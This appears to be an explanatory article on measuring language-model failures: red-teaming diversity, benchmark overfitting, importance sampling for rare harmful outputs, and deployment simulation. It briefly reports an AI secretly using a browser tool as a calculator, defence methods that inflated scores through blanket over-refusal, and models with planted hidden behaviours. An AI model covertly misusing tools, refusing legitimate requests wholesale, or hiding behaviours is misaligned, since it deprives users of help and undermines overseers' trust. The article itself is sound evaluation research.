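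4. A judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for the behaviour, and a second judge assesses the whole set.

Bloom has a setting that controls how varied its tests are. At 0.2, a set of 50 tests consists of ten separate scenarios and four variations on each. Gupta and colleagues generated six sets of tests for a model's tendency to validate delusions, changing only this setting. The second judge, which wasn't shown the setting, generally gave higher diversity scores to sets generated at higher settings.

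This shows that the setting has an effect, but the test is easy to pass because ten scenarios with light variations look repetitive. A high score wouldn't show whether 50 separately written scenarios contain 50 ways of encouraging a delusion or only five.

Variations on one scenario also add less information than new scenarios. If each scenario has m versions and the results of two versions have a correlation of r, then n tests give roughly as precise an average as

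n / [1 + (m − 1)r]

independent tests. For 50 tests in groups of five, a correlation of 0.5 leaves the equivalent of about 17. Bloom's correlation is probably substantial, because some scenarios triggered the behaviour almost every time and others almost never.

The choice of model that writes the scenarios affects what they contain. When Gupta and colleagues asked models for questions that might reveal political bias, GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral ones, while Grok 4 wrote more with a Democratic slant than the other models did. Extra reasoning made little difference to the mix of slants. Using several models might therefore produce a broader set of tests than using one, though Gupta and colleagues measured the slant of the questions, not how many weaknesses they exposed.

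### Diverse programs and edge cases

Quality-diversity search can also produce software tests. Guo and colleagues filled archives with varied programs and used them to generate test inputs for 50 functions not used in the search. They counted how many edge cases, such as empty inputs or negative numbers, the programs from each archive exercised.

Their archives exercised an average of 4.2 edge cases per function, which the paper reports as 34% more than the 3.1 for archives made by the earlier method of Bradley, Dai and colleagues. Programs that solved a problem in different ways tended to handle unusual inputs differently, so this is decent evidence that useful variety in one kind of output can carry over to another.

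However, the baseline was another quality-diversity search, so the experiment can't show how much either archive improves on repeated sampling or on asking a model to list edge cases. A test can also exercise an edge case without finding a bug, and Guo and colleagues don't report how many bugs the tests found.

### Improving one benchmark and nothing else

A narrow set of scenarios can also make a repair look better than it is. Chen and colleagues studied agents that normally optimized several benchmarks at once. To test whether this mattered, they had one team work on prompt injection with only one benchmark. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap to a perfect score on that benchmark, but 2.0% and −11.9% on two others. The negative figure means the model did worse on that benchmark than before training.

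They then repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, each optimizing a different benchmark. The typical agent's best method closed between 24% and 79% of the gap on its own benchmark. When the researchers tested each team's winning method on the three benchmarks the team hadn't seen, the average change was within 0.03 of zero.

Some methods raised their scores by making the model refuse more requests of every kind. A benchmark that contains only harmful requests can't distinguish this from better judgment. On HarmBench, one of the three benchmarks, methods that failed a check for excessive refusals closed 80% of the gap, compared with 29% for those that passed.

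The prompt-injection result comes from a single team, but the jailbreak results make it unlikely to be a fluke. These results don't show how many benchmarks are enough. Five benchmarks that share a blind spot could miss the same failures as one, so a researcher adding tests for sycophancy should look for situations where it would need different fixes.

### Rare responses

Most evaluations take one or a few responses to each prompt, so they will usually miss a failure that occurs once in 1,000 responses. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small models. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most likely token, it gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with ordinary randomness, it gave at least one harmful response to 74% of them.

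Judge errors could inflate this figure, as they can in an archive of attacks. The same judge found that Olmo 3 gave harmful responses to only 18% of requests, so false alarms are probably rare in general, but the judge could make more mistakes with some models than with others.

Generating 10,000 responses is also wasteful, because most are repetitive refusals. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models through Efficient Diverse Response Sampling* (Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty, 2026) keeps the prompt fixed and selects a small, varied set of responses, dropping redundant ones before the model finishes writing them. This method found failures about as often as large-scale sampling, using 8% to 29% of the computation, and the failures were more varied.

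The variety also made these failures more useful for safety training. Attacks worked 24% of the time after training on them, compared with 36% after training on failures from ordinary sampling. But the method deliberately favours unusual responses, so it produces harmful ones much more often than a user would encounter them.

Angell and colleagues wanted the true probability, so they used importance sampling, a standard statistical method for rare events. They make an altered copy of the model that gives harmful responses more often, sample from the copy, and correct for the alteration. With n responses, the estimate is

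(1/n) Σ h(i) × p(i)/q(i),

where h(i) is 1 if response i is harmful and 0 otherwise, p(i) is the original model's probability of giving that response, and q(i) is the copy's.

Suppose 50 of 500 responses from the copy are harmful, and the original model is one-thousandth as likely as the copy to give each of them. The original model's estimated rate of harmful responses is then 50 × 0.001 / 500 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000. A researcher sampling from the original model would need about 10,000 responses to expect one harmful response.

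In the experiments, these estimates required 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match those from ordinary sampling. In a small test of sycophancy, with two models and 20 leading questions, the method was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size.

The correction requires access to the model's internals. It also works badly if the copy rarely gives some kind of harmful response that the original does give, because most estimates would then be too low and an occasional one would be far too high. The copy's harmful responses therefore need to be varied.

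An accurate estimate for one prompt can also be far off for a reworded version of it. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make the request more effective. For one request to Qwen2.5-7B, the estimated probability of a harmful response was 0.02% with the original wording and 45% with the worst rewording.

### Failures nobody has named

More scenarios and samples don't help if nobody recognizes the failure when it appears. Chen and colleagues note that a failure may have no benchmark because it is new, or because it was too mild in weaker models to seem worth measuring. Without a benchmark, their agents have nothing to optimize. The researchers suggest training a model on the histories of earlier AI systems to forecast which failures the next system will have. This might work for failures that grow gradually, but it seems less promising for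 those with no precedent.

An archive has the same limitation when its grid has no row for the failure. Researchers can reduce the problem by asking an auditor to report anything surprising as well as score a fixed list of behaviours, and by having people read some conversations that received normal scores.

Real conversations can also supply situations that testers wouldn't think of. OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* takes recent conversations with an older model, replaces that model's reply with one from a new model, and searches the new replies for unfamiliar problems. AlgeriaTech, a news site, reports that the method revealed "calculator hacking" in GPT-5.1, which had been secretly using a browser tool as a calculator.

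*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* argues that coverage under this approach depends largely on simulating enough conversations and having an audit sensitive enough to find the misbehaviour in them. The audit can still be hard, because a judge may overlook an unfamiliar failure in a real conversation as easily as in an invented one. Old conversations may also leave out things that people will only try once a more capable model is available.

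### Why finding a failure doesn't give its rate

A search for failures deliberately changes the model's inputs. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that automated red-teaming concentrates on prompts that make a model fail, so it shows where the model fails but not how likely those prompts are.

Selecting conversations after the test has a similar effect. *AuditBench* (2026), which tests auditing methods on models with planted hidden behaviours, ran 106 Petri scenarios three times on each model and kept the 50 conversations that looked most concerning or bizarre. This is a sensible way to look for a hidden behaviour, but the share of those 50 that show it can't be used to estimate how often it occurs.

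The correction has the same form as before, except that it now applies to situations as well as responses. Each result needs a weight equal to

(how common the situation is in use) / (how common it is in the tests).

Suppose that a model accepts false claims in 0.1% of ordinary conversations and 40% of long, emotional ones, and that one conversation in 1,000 is long and emotional. The overall failure rate is about 0.14%. A search that runs 900 of its 1,000 tests on long, emotional conversations and 100 on ordinary ones would find about 360 failures, a raw failure rate of 36%.

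After weighting, those 360 failures contribute only 0.04 percentage points. The rest of the true rate comes from ordinary conversations, where 100 tests would find no failures about 90% of the time. The corrected estimate would then be near 0.04%, which is too low. If the tests found one failure in these conversations, the estimate would be about 1%. The correction is right on average, but a researcher needs to test many more ordinary conversations to get a reliable estimate.

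For a quality-diversity search, the weights are usually unknown because each prompt depends on the results of earlier ones and the archive discards most of what the search tried. It is easier to draw a fresh random sample of conversations within each cell, measure the failure rate, and multiply it by the cell's share of real use. The prompt stored in the cell can't replace that sample because the search selected it for being unusually effective.

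Some methods avoid the problem by fixing the distribution of prompts before they search. Eshra and colleagues generate prompts from a defined random process and search in stages for increasingly severe behaviour. If 10% of prompts produce a very long response, 10% of those produce an even longer one, and 20% of those pass the final threshold, the probability that a prompt passes the final threshold is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.2%. The method needs as few as 200 evaluations. But its prompts are artificial, and the researchers warn that the results are meant for comparing models, not for estimating how often users will see the behaviour.

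Angell and colleagues try to predict risk on untested prompts. If F is the share of prompts whose probability of a harmful response is at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds it is 1 − F^n. With F at 99.9%, that chance is 63% for 1,000 new prompts. The predictions were accurate in their test, but they had randomly split one collection of reworded requests in two. Most requests probably had versions in both halves, which makes the test easier than predicting risk on requests from new users.

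OpenAI's simulation uses prompts much closer to real use, and the company can check its forecasts after release. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the researchers finalized their estimates for GPT-5.4 before seeing usage data. According to a forum post about the work, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, when a category's rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, they predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time.

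This evidence is strong for fairly common failures, but AlgeriaTech reports that the method can't reliably detect behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a model answered a billion messages a day, a failure that occurred once in a million messages would happen 1,000 times a day and could still go undetected.

### What a filled archive can support

A single confirmed attack refutes the claim that a model never behaves in a certain way. An archive with a confirmed attack in every cell also shows that failures occur in many kinds of situation, if the cells differ in ways that matter. But it doesn't show how often users will encounter those failures. Two models could both have successful attacks in all 100 cells of a Rainbow Teaming grid even if one failed a thousand times as often in ordinary use.

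Claims of safety depend on the cells where the search found nothing, and those cells are harder to interpret. If twenty independent attempts in a cell all fail, the success rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Attempts in an evolutionary search aren't independent, so the rate could be even higher. The model may also never have reached the situation the cell describes, as happened with the passenger limit.

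An empty cell is better evidence that a model lacks a weakness if the search usually finds the weaknesses that exist. Researchers can measure how often it finds them by planting weaknesses in models. Bloom, for example, distinguished models with planted quirks from ordinary models for nine out of ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often as the model with the planted quirk.

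Suppose a cell has a 50% chance of containing a weakness before the search. If the search would find an existing weakness 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 9%. If it would find one only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to about 44%. This calculation applies only to weaknesses like the planted ones, which somebody had to think of first.

A developer could reasonably claim that a search of a stated size, with a known success rate at finding planted weaknesses, found confirmed failures in 12 of 100 listed situations. To claim that the model is safe enough to release, the developer would also need to estimate how often each failure occurs in use and how much harm it would do, and to account for situations not on the list.
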